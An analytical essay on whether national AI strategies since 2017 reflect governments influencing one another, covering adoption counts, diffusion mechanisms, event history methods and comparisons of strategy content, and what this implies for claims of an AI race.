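# Do national AI strategies respond to each other, and what that means for racing

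## National AI strategies since 2017 and the question of mutual influence

A national AI strategy is a government document that deals only with artificial intelligence and covers the whole country. Most observers regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first. By the end of 2025, nearly half of the world's governments had one, and many had also passed AI laws. Strategies spread fast enough to raise the question of whether governments were influencing one another. Political scientists call such influence policy diffusion, in which earlier adoptions make later ones more likely or shape their content. The answer bears on officials' frequent claim that countries are in an AI race, because racing requires responding to a competitor.

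### What a strategy contains

The definition above follows *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which looked for strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states. The paper counts a national plan as a strategy if it is about AI alone and covers the whole country, even if it is called an "action plan" or a "policy framework". It excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for one sector or one part of government, such as Canada's AI strategy for its civil service.

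Most strategies combine goals, such as building skills or becoming a leader in AI, with means of reaching them and principles such as privacy and transparency. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares 25 countries' strategies under eight headings, which give a fair idea of what strategies usually cover: AI in public services, ethics, regulation, the environment, international cooperation, public funding, conditions for business, and worker retraining.

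Canada's 2017 strategy was mostly a research programme. The government provided 125 million Canadian dollars, and CIFAR, a research institute, ran the programme, which focused on talent, research hubs and thought leadership, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). China's New Generation AI Development Plan followed a few months later with the much larger aim of making China the world leader in AI by 2030, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). Scholars have described China's approach as a mixture of economic development, international competition, social governance and ethical debate. A count of national strategies includes both documents without showing how much their aims differ.

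It also records strategies whether or not anyone carried them out. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, treats strategies as good evidence of what institutions want but poor evidence of what they went on to do. This matters a good deal for any argument about racing, because a government can publish a strategy without buying any chips.

### The adoption record

Faveri and Bhasin report that 49 countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 governments were preparing one, and five more had called for one.

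Those totals work out at about twelve new countries a year up to 2020, between nine and ten a year in 2021 and 2022, and nine a year after that. So the pace did not pick up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Faveri and Bhasin write that publication sped up "particularly after 2020", which seems inconsistent with their own totals. They also read 74 strategies closely, all in English and some of them updates of earlier ones. The most common year of publication was 2019, with 18 strategies, followed by 2024, with 12.

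Part of the slowdown is that rich countries had already written their first strategies. The consultancy Oxford Insights, in its *Government AI Readiness Index* (2024), found that fewer strategies were appearing each year and attributed this mainly to higher-income countries. Half of the strategies published or announced in that edition's year came from low and lower-middle-income countries. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) also found that emerging economies accounted for more than half of new strategies in 2024. The poorest countries still lag far behind. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, counted only six strategies from the least developed countries by the end of 2023.

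Other trackers often arrive at lower numbers, for several reasons:

- **When they looked.** In December 2020 Stanford HAI counted Canada and "more than 30" other countries and regions, where Faveri and Bhasin have 49 for the same date. Both leave out general digital strategies, so the definition probably does not explain the gap. Faveri and Bhasin searched years later and went through a list of every state, which turns up documents that a count made at the time would miss. Radu, who has more than 80 countries, stopped at mid-2025.
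- **What they count.** The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a database that many people cite for this purpose. In March 2025 *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) held over 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. Those are initiatives of every kind, and the number of places that have sent some in is not a number of strategies.
- **What they call finished.** Faveri and Bhasin list Mexico and South Africa as having strategies. Stanford HAI has both still under development.

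Some counts are higher. UNCTAD counts 89 strategies by the end of 2023, and *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) reports that over 94 countries had created or were implementing one by April 2024. If both figures covered only published strategies, almost no new ones would have appeared in the following year and a half. Both figures rest on the same Stanford data, which separate published strategies from those in development, and the larger totals probably include some of each.

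Faveri and Bhasin's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The country list in their appendix has 93 published strategies and 32 in progress, instead of 95 and 30. Both pairs add up to 125, so two countries seem to have moved from one category to the other. This does not change the overall picture of a fast start and a long, steady spread, but it matters for determining whether one country followed another, because that requires the right year for each.

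### Three explanations

This record can be read as a sign that governments influenced each other, and Faveri and Bhasin lean toward that reading. They describe the spread as "a structured process of cumulative adoption", in which Canada, China and Finland, the three countries that published in 2017, set the language that later strategies used. Stanford HAI also lists policy diffusion as a cause of the recent growth, along with international cooperation and technical assistance. But neither tested the idea. Faveri and Bhasin measured convergence, which means that policies become more alike over time and can happen without diffusion. They say that the causal mechanisms "remain underexplored".

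National strategies might converge, for instance, because of a common shock, an event that moves many governments at once without any influence between them. The release of ChatGPT is the standard example. Ministers in Nairobi and Oslo could each try it, worry about jobs, and order a strategy without considering what the other was doing. Faveri and Bhasin warn against inferring communication or coercion from independent responses that happen at the same time. The steady pace of first strategies after 2022 is some evidence against ChatGPT being their main cause, though it may well have changed the content of later strategies and updates.

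Some shocks are harder to classify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched much more expensive American ones. In a later edition of the Oxford Insights index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) describe the release as the surprise that disrupted a year of billion-dollar announcements. It was news about technology for countries like Uruguay, but the US government also learned something about a rival.

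The remaining explanation is domestic. Governments want growth, run hospitals and have ministries that compete for budgets, so they would have reason to write an AI strategy even if no other country had one. Iida and colleagues contrast the headline efforts of the United States and China with the "quieter work" of many other governments, which were asking how AI might serve their own political priorities. Estonia's AI Leap, a programme that brings AI into schools, follows the model of the country's own Tiger Leap of the 1990s.

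All three can be true of a single document. A ministry may want a growth programme for its own reasons, get the cabinet's attention because of ChatGPT, and borrow the chapter headings from a neighbouring country's strategy. The useful question is whether this government would have published the same thing at the same time if the others had not published theirs. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers try to estimate it with statistical tests of diffusion.

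### Four routes of influence

If governments did influence each other, they could have done so in different ways, and what to expect next depends heavily on which.

Competition means that a government acts to avoid losing investment, talent, markets or power to a rival that has acted. President Trump gave such a motive in 2025, when he called American dominance in AI a national security imperative because "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies".

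Learning means a government changes its view of what works after seeing results elsewhere. A finance ministry would be learning if, before paying for research hubs, it checked whether Canada's hubs had kept their scientists in the country.

Emulation means that a government adopts a policy because respected or similar states have it, regardless of the policy's results. Nearly every strategy now promises ethical AI, and a government is emulating if it adds an ethics chapter because a credible strategy is supposed to have one.

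Coercion is when a stronger state or organization changes another's policy through threats, conditions or rewards. The United States would be coercing other countries if it sold advanced chips only to those that adopted American export controls, which are the licensing rules and bans that restrict sales of such technology abroad.

Real cases can be hard to classify as learning, emulation or coercion. The African Union has a continental AI strategy, and its members' national strategies resemble it closely. Faveri and Bhasin call this lesson-drawing, a term that implies learning, but they suggest it happens because many members have little capacity to design AI policy and so use the regional document as a template. Adopting a template because it is available, before anyone knows whether it works, is closer to emulation. According to a summary of the Oxford Insights index on the development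 website ICTworks, international organisations helped African governments such as Rwanda's and Senegal's write their strategies. This is influence, but not clearly by another government, and it would be coercion only if the help came with conditions. Malta updated its strategy to fit the EU's AI Act. This resembles coercion because the Act binds Malta, but Malta is a member of the body that passed it.

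Of the four, only competition necessarily involves rivalry. Learning can even lead a government to do less, if it learns that another government's programme wasted money. Emulation could spread strategies around the world without any government trying to get ahead of another.

### Interdependence, races and escalating races

People who say that countries are racing on AI may mean any of three things, and each claims more than the one before.

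The weakest form of influence is interdependence, in which one government's choice changes the probability or the content of another's. This can run in only one direction. If Kenya borrows from Canada's strategy, Kenya's choice depends on Canada's, but Canada may not even notice. UNCTAD warns of this sort of effect when it says that the AI policies of major economies can spill over onto the options of other countries. Interdependence can also push a government to spend more without any race. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that more countries are training their own AI models from scratch because they fear that foreign providers might cut them off. Such models now make up about 40 percent of the national model projects it tracks. These governments are reacting to what others might do, but they are trying to protect themselves from losing a supplier, not to outdo it, and the supplier is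 not speeding up because of them.

In a race, each side keeps increasing its effort because the other does. Showing that two governments are racing therefore requires evidence that each has responded to the other, over more than one round, by committing more money, chips or people, or by loosening rules. Publishing strategies in the same year does not meet that standard, and neither does spending more every year if each government would have done so anyway.

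A race escalates when each side reacts strongly enough to the other that both efforts keep growing. Suppose one country adds 10 units of spending, and each side then answers every extra unit from the other with half a unit of its own. The successive additions are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, so the two countries are racing, but their total added spending never passes 20. If each side answers with 1.2 units instead, the additions are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, growing until something outside the exchange stops them. Evidence that two governments react to each other is therefore not enough to tell whether the result is dangerous without knowing how strongly they react.

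The word "race" is a poor guide here because sources use it in different senses. Stanford HAI's *AI Policy and National Strategies* (2021) says governments "have raced" to put AI policies in place, which seems to mean only that they hurried. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the word in a stronger sense, saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that it is imperative for the country and its allies to win. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole "should not be classified as 'arms race'", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon.

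These two positions contradict each other less than they appear to, because the scholars are disputing what kind of technology AI is, while the White House is making a claim about what its rivals are doing. Two governments could drive up each other's spending on a general-purpose technology just as they could on missiles, and the scholars accept that an AI race could include an arms race in military applications. The White House names its competitors' efforts as a reason for its own. That is evidence of how the administration justifies its policy, but it does not establish that the policy would have been different without those efforts, or that the competitors are reacting in turn.

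## How researchers separate influence from coincidence

When two governments publish similar AI strategies a year apart, one may have influenced the other, or the governments may simply be alike. It is hard to tell which, and social scientists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton. In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor used correlations among the marriage customs of some 350 societies to argue that one custom gave rise to another. Galton asked how many of those societies had got their customs from a common source. If neighbours had copied whole sets of customs from each other, Tylor had far fewer independent cases than he thought.

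Policy researchers usually start with a cluster of similar policies and try to work out whether any copying took place. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, illustrate a common shock with people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, each responding to the rain rather than to each other. Even without a common shock, similar countries may adopt similar policies independently. Sweden published its AI strategy in 2018 and Denmark in 2019. Danish officials very likely knew about the Swedish document, but Denmark is also a small, rich country with good universities and a highly digital civil service, and might have produced a similar strategy without it.

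Adoption of a policy can follow an S-shaped curve whether or not governments influence each other. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) shows that economic and political liberalisation followed this curve, which scholars associate with diffusion. A few countries started hesitantly, then adoption rose rapidly and levelled off. But the running total would also be S-shaped if each country adopted the policy when it was ready, regardless of what others did, and most became ready around the middle of the period.

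### Event history analysis

Event history analysis, which political scientists borrowed from medical research on survival, compares countries that are alike in most respects but have different peers. The researcher gives every country that could adopt a strategy one row of data per year. The outcome is 0 in each year without a strategy and 1 in the year the country publishes one. After that, the country drops out of the data because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The model estimates the hazard, the chance that a country adopts in a given year if it has not already done so.

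Each row also contains the possible causes. Some describe the country itself, such as its income or the number of AI researchers it has. Another is the spatial lag, which measures how many of the country's relevant peers had adopted by the previous year. (The name comes from geography, but the peers need not be nearby.) A standard version of the model is

h_i(t) = h0(t) exp(b x_it + r S_i,t-1)

Here h_i(t) is the hazard for country i in year t, and h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the rate at which countries would adopt in that year if everything inside the brackets were zero. x_it contains the country's domestic characteristics, and b measures how much they matter. S_i,t-1 is the spatial lag. To calculate it, the researcher gives the peers weights that add up to 1, then sums the weights of those that have adopted. It runs from 0, when no peer has a strategy, to 1, when they all do. The coefficient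 r measures how strongly the peers' adoptions are associated with the country's own.

Suppose a country has ten trade rivals of equal weight, six of them have a strategy, and r is 0.8. S is then 0.6, and the country's hazard is exp(0.48), or about 1.6, times that of an otherwise identical country whose rivals have no strategies. If the country without adopting rivals has a 10 percent chance of adopting in a year, the country with six has about a 16 percent chance. Over three years, with nothing else changing, their chances are 27 percent and 41 percent. If the six adopters are instead minor rivals with only 0.3 of the total weight, the hazard ratio falls to exp(0.24), or about 1.3.

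The one-year lag puts the supposed cause before the effect, but the model then misses fast reactions. A government that responds to a rival within months, or acts on a plan the rival has announced but not yet published, appears to have acted independently.

### How a common shock inflates the estimate

The estimate of r is reliable only if the other terms in the formula capture everything else that makes countries adopt strategies around the same time, and a common shock is easy to leave out.

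In a hypothetical world where governments ignore each other completely, the true r is zero. For some years, each country without a strategy has a 5 percent chance of adopting one each year, and the share of its peers that have one, S, averages 10 percent. Then a striking new AI system is released, and the chance of adoption rises to 15 percent everywhere. Over the following years, S averages 50 percent. The hazard has tripled while S has risen by 0.4. If the model has a constant baseline, only S can account for the change, so the estimate of r is about ln(3)/0.4, or 2.7. Although no government has influenced another, that estimate implies that a country whose peers have all adopted is nearly 16 times as likely to adopt as one whose peers have not.

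The usual remedy is to add a dummy variable for each year, which gives every year its own baseline. The estimate then rests on differences between countries in the same year, so a shock that affects all countries equally drops out. But shocks rarely do. ChatGPT probably made more of an impression on ministers in countries where many people could use it, and those countries also trade with each other and belong to the same organisations. Suppose that in one year the hazard is 20 percent in well-connected countries, where 60 percent of peers have adopted, and 10 percent in other countries, where 20 percent of peers have. Year dummies cannot remove that gap, so the estimate of r is ln(2)/0.4, or 1.7, although the true value is still zero. Adding a good measure of connectedness to the domestic variables would solve this, if the researcher thinks to include one.

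Year dummies also remove some real influence. If governments adopt a strategy because most of the world already has one, the share of other countries with a strategy is practically the same for every government in a given year, so the dummies absorb its effect along with that of common shocks such as the release of ChatGPT. A test with year dummies can therefore detect only influence that runs through particular peers.

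### Using peers to tell the mechanisms apart

Even a sound estimate of r shows only that governments influence each other. To find out how, researchers change the weights, because each mechanism should work through different countries. To test for competition, they give weight to countries that sell the same goods to the same markets or seek the same investors. For learning, they give weight to adopters that got good results. For emulation, they give it to prestigious states, or to states that share a language, a religion or membership of an organisation. For coercion, they usually measure how much a country depends on a powerful state or lender that wants the policy. Researchers have traditionally given weight to neighbours, but this is probably the least informative choice, because a government may compete with, learn from and imitate a neighbour at the same time.

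Simmons and Elkins (2004), in *The Globalization of Liberalization*, applied this approach to economic policy. They studied when governments opened or closed their capital accounts (investment flows) and current accounts (payments for trade), and when they changed their exchange rate systems. Policies tended to follow those of a country's economic competitors and of its sociocultural peers, so domestic explanations were not enough. The first result is fairly easy to interpret, because investors can move their money to whichever country treats them better. The second is harder. Simmons and Elkins read it as a form of learning, in which governments look to similar countries for suitable models, but it could also be emulation, because a government can follow a similar country without checking whether the policy worked there.

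*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviewed this research under four theories, which correspond to emulation, coercion, competition and learning. It compared the theories and ways of telling them apart, but did not run a new test. In the conclusion to an edited volume of studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation. They doubted that governments learn, at least in the textbook sense of weighing all the evidence, because they thought this demanded more information and better inference than governments can manage.

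They expected competition to matter where investors can connect a policy directly with their returns, as they can with taxes or capital controls. By that standard, countries are unlikely to compete through AI strategies, because few investors will move a laboratory in response to a strategy document. Competition through tax breaks for data centres is more likely.

### Four mechanisms in one model

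American smoking laws show most clearly how much the mechanisms overlap. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. Their data had a row for every city, year and type of law, giving more than 34,000 observations. Their model included year dummies and a separate variable for each mechanism.

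To measure learning, they used the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the law. A rise of ten percentage points went with 49 percent higher odds of adoption. To measure imitation, their word for emulation, they looked at whether the nearest bigger city had the law. If it did, the odds of adoption were roughly three times as high.

Competition had the opposite effect, because a town that bans smoking in restaurants may lose customers to the next town. For each city, Shipan and Volden added up the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law and divided it by the city's own population. If neither had the law, a town beside a city five times its size would score 5, and the city would score 0.2. The odds of adopting the law were 33 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in this score. Competition could therefore speed up AI subsidies and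 hold back AI regulation, so researchers have to decide in advance whether they expect it to raise or lower the odds of adoption.

Coercion by state governments also made cities less likely to pass laws. The odds of a city adopting a law fell by 26 percent once the state had a similar one, and by 94 percent if the state forbade cities to pass their own.

Those figures all come from testing one mechanism at a time, as most earlier studies had done. When Shipan and Volden put the four mechanisms into a single model, the learning coefficient fell by about a fifth, the competition coefficient by a quarter and the imitation coefficient by more than half, while the coercion estimates hardly changed. In the combined model, a bigger neighbour's law raised the odds by about 58 percent instead of tripling them. Much of what had looked like imitation of one big city was influence from cities across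 the state.

Shipan and Volden also tested timing by replacing each measure with its value two years earlier. A city that wants to resemble a leader should copy it quickly or not at all, so the effect of imitation should fade faster than the others. Evidence about results stays useful, and a neighbour without a smoking ban remains a competitor until it adopts one. The imitation coefficient again fell by nearly half and was barely significant, while the learning and competition coefficients fell by less than a quarter.

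They also found that bigger cities learned more, imitated less and worried less about competition. If countries behave the same way, a single r for all of them would average large states that copy hardly anyone with small ones that copy a good deal.

The weak point is the learning variable, which does not measure whether the smoking bans worked. Shipan and Volden call it the "opportunity to learn" and defend it by noting that cities rarely repealed the bans and that later research found them effective. That defense is reasonable for smoking bans. They accept that it is harder to say what anyone has learned when evidence of success is limited, and it is limited for AI strategies.

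### How poorly researchers measure the mechanisms

Shipan and Volden at least tested their variables against each other. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded which indicators each used for learning, emulation and competition. They left out coercion because, in their view, diffusion has no central actor directing it.

They argue that a valid measure of learning has to include information about success. Of the 47 times an article used an indicator for learning, only 18 involved success. In ten cases the indicator was geographic proximity. For competition, researchers used trade flows five times and structural equivalence 13 times. Structural equivalence means that two countries hold similar positions in a network, for example by exporting to the same markets. Researchers used it almost as often for emulation, 12 times. So one researcher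 could report that countries compete and another that they imitate each other, from much the same data. Measures of emulation were the least consistent. Researchers commonly used joint membership of organisations, structural equivalence and proximity, and did not agree on which was right. Articles published after 2008 measured learning and competition a little more consistently, but not emulation.

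Maggetti and Gilardi conclude that the standard design, a spatial lag built from some measure of proximity or similarity, can reliably establish that governments influence each other, but is "quite blunt" for identifying the mechanism. Their confidence that it can establish influence seems generous, because a shock that affects some governments more than others can easily inflate the same coefficient. They advise measuring one mechanism well instead of several badly, but leaving out the others can distort the estimate. Shipan and Volden's estimate of imitation was more than twice as large before they controlled for the other mechanisms.

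The order in which countries adopted strategies is only part of the evidence. The table below shows what each mechanism, and a common shock, should imply for the timing of adoption, the content of strategies, and what governments do afterwards. The timing column draws partly on Shipan and Volden's reasoning, and the other columns follow from the definitions.

| | Timing | Peers that matter | Content | Follow-through |
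|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Soon after a rival acts, and again if the rival does more | Rivals for investment, talent, markets or power | Measures aimed at the rival's advantages, such as matching subsidies | Money, chips or looser rules, on a scale that tracks the rival's |
| Learning | After a delay, once results are known | Countries with visible results, good or bad | Keeps what worked elsewhere and drops what failed | Funds the parts that worked; may also mean deciding against the policy |
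| Emulation | Quickly after a respected state adopts, then fading | Prestigious or similar states, and fellow members of organisations | Familiar headings and wording, whatever the local needs | Often weak, since having the document is most of the point |
| Coercion | After a demand, deadline or offer | The state or body applying the pressure | Matches what the stronger party asked for | As far as the stronger party checks; may lapse when pressure ends |
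| Common shock | Many countries soon after the event | None, after allowing for exposure to the event | Addresses the event, with details that vary by country | Depends on domestic needs and money |

Several of these patterns look alike. A prestigious state's strategy and a startling new product can both produce a burst of adoptions within a year or two. A government may also move soon after another country does, whether it fears that country or admires it. The last column probably separates competition from emulation best, because a government that wants to look modern can stop after publishing a strategy, while one that fears losing its chip industry has to spend money. Event history analysis of first strategies uses only the first two columns.

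### What limits a test on AI strategies

No published event history study appears to test these mechanisms against each other for national AI strategies. In some of the closest work, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026) ran what they call an event study around each country's first strategy. They tested whether indicators such as digital public services and broadband access improved afterwards, not what led governments to adopt strategies. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. These results are weak evidence about whether governments carried out their strategies, because the data end in 2023 and broadband networks do not change much in a year or two.

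In an undergraduate thesis, *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, McIlvaney (2025) tested whether a country's level of democracy predicts how many AI policies of various kinds it has, across the 69 countries in the OECD's database. The results were inconclusive, which McIlvaney attributes to the small sample. McIlvaney tested only this one domestic characteristic and did not try to measure what other countries were doing.

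Anyone who ran the study would have about a hundred adoptions to work with, since Faveri and Bhasin count 95 up to the end of 2025. The precision of r depends mainly on the number of adoptions, so having 205 countries in the data helps less than it seems to. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about ten events (here, adoptions) per coefficient, which would allow about nine coefficients. Giving each year from 2017 to 2025 its own baseline would use nearly all of them, leaving little room for income, research capacity or even one group of peers. A smooth time trend needs fewer coefficients, but it doesn't remove the effect of sudden shocks from the estimate.

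A rough calculation suggests that such a test could detect little. Suppose again that each country has ten equally weighted rivals, chosen at random, and that 40 percent of countries have a strategy. The share of rivals with a strategy, S, would then typically differ between countries by about 15 percentage points. With 95 adoptions, the standard error of r would be about 0.7, so an estimate of 0.8, as in the earlier example, would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly -0.5 to 2.1. Rivals' strategies could slightly discourage adoption, make it eight times as likely, or have any effect in between. Real rivals are not random, and if adopters cluster together, S will vary more and the interval will shrink. But clustering also makes it harder to rule out similar countries and uneven shocks as explanations.

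The adoptions are also bunched in time, with about half before 2021. Governments often need a year or more to write a strategy, so one that published in 2019 may have decided to write its strategy before most of its peers had published anything. Decision dates would be a better measure than publication dates, but researchers would have to find them country by country. The trackers also disagree on publication dates, and a wrong date for one country adds error to the spatial lag of all its peers.

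For national AI strategies, the groups of peers overlap even more than they did for American cities. Germany and France are neighbours, export rivals, respected states and members of the same organisations, and both published strategies in 2018. In December of that year, the European Commission encouraged every EU member, in its coordinated plan on AI, to have a strategy by mid-2019. A burst of European strategies in 2019 would be consistent with that request, with imitation of France and Germany, or with competition against them, and the spatial lags for all three would rise together. Countries had little chance to learn from each other's strategies in those years, because hardly any had produced results.

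More data of the same kind would still not fully capture racing, because each country leaves the dataset after its first response. If Britain wrote a strategy because of France, and France then doubled its spending because of Britain, the data would show only the first step. Tracking the later steps requires an action-reaction model of how each side's effort changes with the other's, fitted to spending or another quantity that governments can keep raising.

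Maggetti and Gilardi suggest moving to the subnational level when national data cannot measure a mechanism properly. Federal countries offer more adopters, all exposed to the same national events. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that qualitative methods can also detect diffusion and tell its mechanisms apart. In process tracing, for example, a researcher follows a single decision through drafts, minutes and interviews. If a ministry had a complete draft before its neighbour published, the neighbour's document cannot explain that draft. If the draft changed the week after, and the new passages use the neighbour's wording, influence is much more likely. Statements of motive need more caution, since a minister who wants a bigger budget has good reason to mention a rival even if the rival had no influence on the plan.

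## Copying and learning between governments

Hardly anyone has traced AI strategies through their drafts and meeting minutes, so the evidence about copying comes mostly from comparing the published documents. Several research teams have done this on a large scale and found that governments make many of the same promises, but the teams disagree about which governments resemble each other.

### What 74 strategies share

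Faveri and Bhasin read each of their 74 strategies once to build a list of recurring elements, which they sorted into goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles. They then reread every strategy and scored it 1 for each element they found and 0 for each they didn't, copying the passage that supported each 1 into a spreadsheet. The finished list has six goals, eleven approaches and five principles, most of them divided into narrower codes.

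| Element | Type | Strategies that have it, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | Approaches | Fewer than 30 each |
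| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

The most common elements of national AI strategies are things a government can promise without upsetting anyone. Commitments that take time or leave some people worse off, such as consulting the public or passing laws, are less common. Nearly every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than a third make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin warn that this gap could amount to ethics washing.

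The codes are broad, which makes the strategies look more alike than they are. Spain got its mark for supporting research partly because its universities had created new degree courses and its government offered training grants. A country that built a national laboratory would get the same mark. Radu, who compared 25 countries in more detail, found that they face the same problems but have "crafted different sets of solutions". Some governments have many subsidies, tax credits and purchasing rules to get firms using AI, while others barely mention them. A minority want to lead on technical standards, while most defer to existing international ones.

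The low figure for national security, 15 out of 74, may understate how many governments think of AI as a military matter. Faveri and Bhasin note in a footnote that governments may put their security aims in separate defence documents, as Canada did in its *Defence Industrial Strategy* of February 2026. They also left out the Canadian military's own AI strategy because it covers only one sector.

Faveri and Bhasin also report that convergence sped up after 2020, but the evidence for this is thin. They plotted how many strategies included each element in each year, and that number rises when governments publish more strategies. They acknowledge this problem, but decided against percentages because some years have as few as three strategies. Comparing the 35 strategies from 2020 or earlier with the 39 later ones would have helped, but they don't report that comparison. Their definition of convergence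 also requires movement from different starting points. Building capacity and becoming a leader were common goals in every year, so the strategies seem to have been similar on these from the start. Explainability and reliability are better candidates for convergence, because governments mentioned them noticeably more often after 2020.

### Why similarity is weak evidence of copying

Emulation should produce strategies that share goals but differ in their instruments. A government that wants a respectable strategy can borrow the visible parts, such as ambitions and the ethics chapter, and leave its ministries to work out the programmes. Faveri and Bhasin compare their results to research on European strategies for natural resources, where governments agreed on the rhetoric but took completely different approaches.

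But the other explanations predict much the same thing. Any government writing an AI strategy is likely to fund some research, whether or not it has read another country's. Governments competing for the same investment would all seek leadership, each using its own strengths. Even careful learning could lead governments to choose different policy instruments. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, advise each country to strengthen what it already does well and use AI to move into neighbouring industries that add more value. Governments that followed this advice would have similar aims but quite different programmes.

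Matches on common elements are weak evidence of copying. Suppose country A's strategy contains some element. Country B's strategy will contain it too if B copied from A, and will contain it about as often as other countries' strategies do if B worked alone. A match therefore multiplies the odds that B copied by 1 divided by the share of strategies that have the element. For supporting research, that is 74/71, or 1.04, which barely changes the odds. For becoming an AI leader it is 1.25, for human rights 3.2 and for national security 4.9. If the elements are independent, matches on all four of the most common ones multiply the odds by 1.7, which is less than a single match on human rights.

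Unusual features, and especially unusual wording, are therefore better evidence of copying than common ones. But if every government has absorbed the idea that a proper strategy covers ethics, the share of strategies that cover it is high because of emulation, and comparing pairs of countries will not reveal that.

New Zealand may have felt pressure of this general kind. According to CDO Magazine's *New Zealand Unveils First National AI Strategy to Accelerate Responsible Adoption* (2025), it was the only OECD member without an AI strategy until it published one in 2025. Being the last rich country without one is awkward, and that would be a motive for emulation. But New Zealand went without a strategy for years, and then wrote one that suited a small country. The minister, Shane Reti, said the aim was to be a good place to adopt and test AI, not to compete in building expensive models like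 Google's or OpenAI's.

Regional templates look like an easier case. In the African Union, Faveri and Bhasin found only two national goals that were missing from the continental strategy. EU members agree with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation, but pay less attention than it does to diversity and inclusion and more to human rights and national security. The Nordic and Baltic countries share just five goals with their regional strategy, which seems more a declaration of values than a plan.

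However, some of the resemblance between regional and national strategies may come from regional officials summarising what their members had already decided. The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, after Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2021) had published theirs. Faveri and Bhasin treat the Commission's 2025 action plan as the EU's regional strategy, and most EU members had written at least one strategy by then. Kenya's strategy, which aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, was published in 2025, so it could have drawn on the African Union's.

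### Grouping strategies by vocabulary

J.P. Singh, a political scientist at George Mason University, and his colleagues let a computer sort the documents. For *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance* (2026), Singh, Dua and Shehu analysed 60 sets of documents, from 53 countries, the EU and six organisations in or close to the United Nations system. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to appear together. Each group is a topic, and the method treats every document as a mixture of topics:

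p(w | d) = θ_d1 φ_1w + θ_d2 φ_2w + ... + θ_dK φ_Kw

Here p(w | d) is the probability that a word picked at random from document d is w. θ_dk is the share of topic k in the document, φ_kw is the probability of w within topic k, and K is the number of topics. Suppose 70 percent of a strategy comes from a topic in which "startup" makes up 2 percent of the words, and 30 percent from a topic in which it makes up 0.5 percent. "Startup" should then be about 1.55 percent of the text. The computer does the reverse, finding the topics and shares that best account for the words in all the documents.

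The results depend on settings the researcher chooses, including the number of topics. To reduce this dependence, Singh and colleagues ran thousands of models with different settings. This produced 2,400 candidate topics, and they merged similar ones until 18 were left.

Many strategies fall into regional groups. Most Latin American countries in the sample share a topic with Spain, and most EU members share one with the EU itself. Canada, China and the United States each have a topic that no other country shares to any notable degree. Finland shares a topic only with Sweden.

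This finding fits poorly with Faveri and Bhasin's suggestion that Canada, China and Finland set the language for everyone else, because governments that took their language from those three should share more vocabulary. The two findings are easier to reconcile if governments picked up the general ideas, which Faveri and Bhasin coded by meaning, and expressed them in their own terms. Singh and colleagues compare this to a fixed-price menu from which each country chooses.

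Vocabulary can also mislead. The Latin American topic includes the word "axis", a translation of *eje*, the usual Spanish word for a main strand of a plan. The similarity between countries in this group may come partly from the Spanish language, although the group also includes Brazil and Turkey. If the group is real, Faveri and Bhasin would have largely missed it, because they read only strategies in English. They say this excluded 11 strategies, but their appendix lists 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages, including those of six Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

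The EU is the clearest case of influence in Singh and colleagues' results. The Commission asked member states to write strategies and had its own before many of them did. Singh and colleagues describe the influence as reciprocal and consensual, since the members also shape what the EU does. But the EU's topic appears in the strategies of 11 countries outside the EU, among them Singapore, Saudi Arabia, India and Uganda, as well as those of 19 members. Its typical subjects are programmes, ministerial initiatives, labour markets and action plans. Its presence outside the EU could reflect the EU's influence or simply the way ministries write.

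The World Bank's writing shares a topic, covering investment, start-ups, farming and blockchain, with that of Mauritius, India, Uganda, Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Singh and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the Bank's long-standing role in developing countries. Pressure from a lender is unlikely to explain the whole group, because Qatar and the Emirates are rich and do not borrow from the Bank. Some overlap would occur anyway, because the Bank and the governments of emerging markets both write about those markets.

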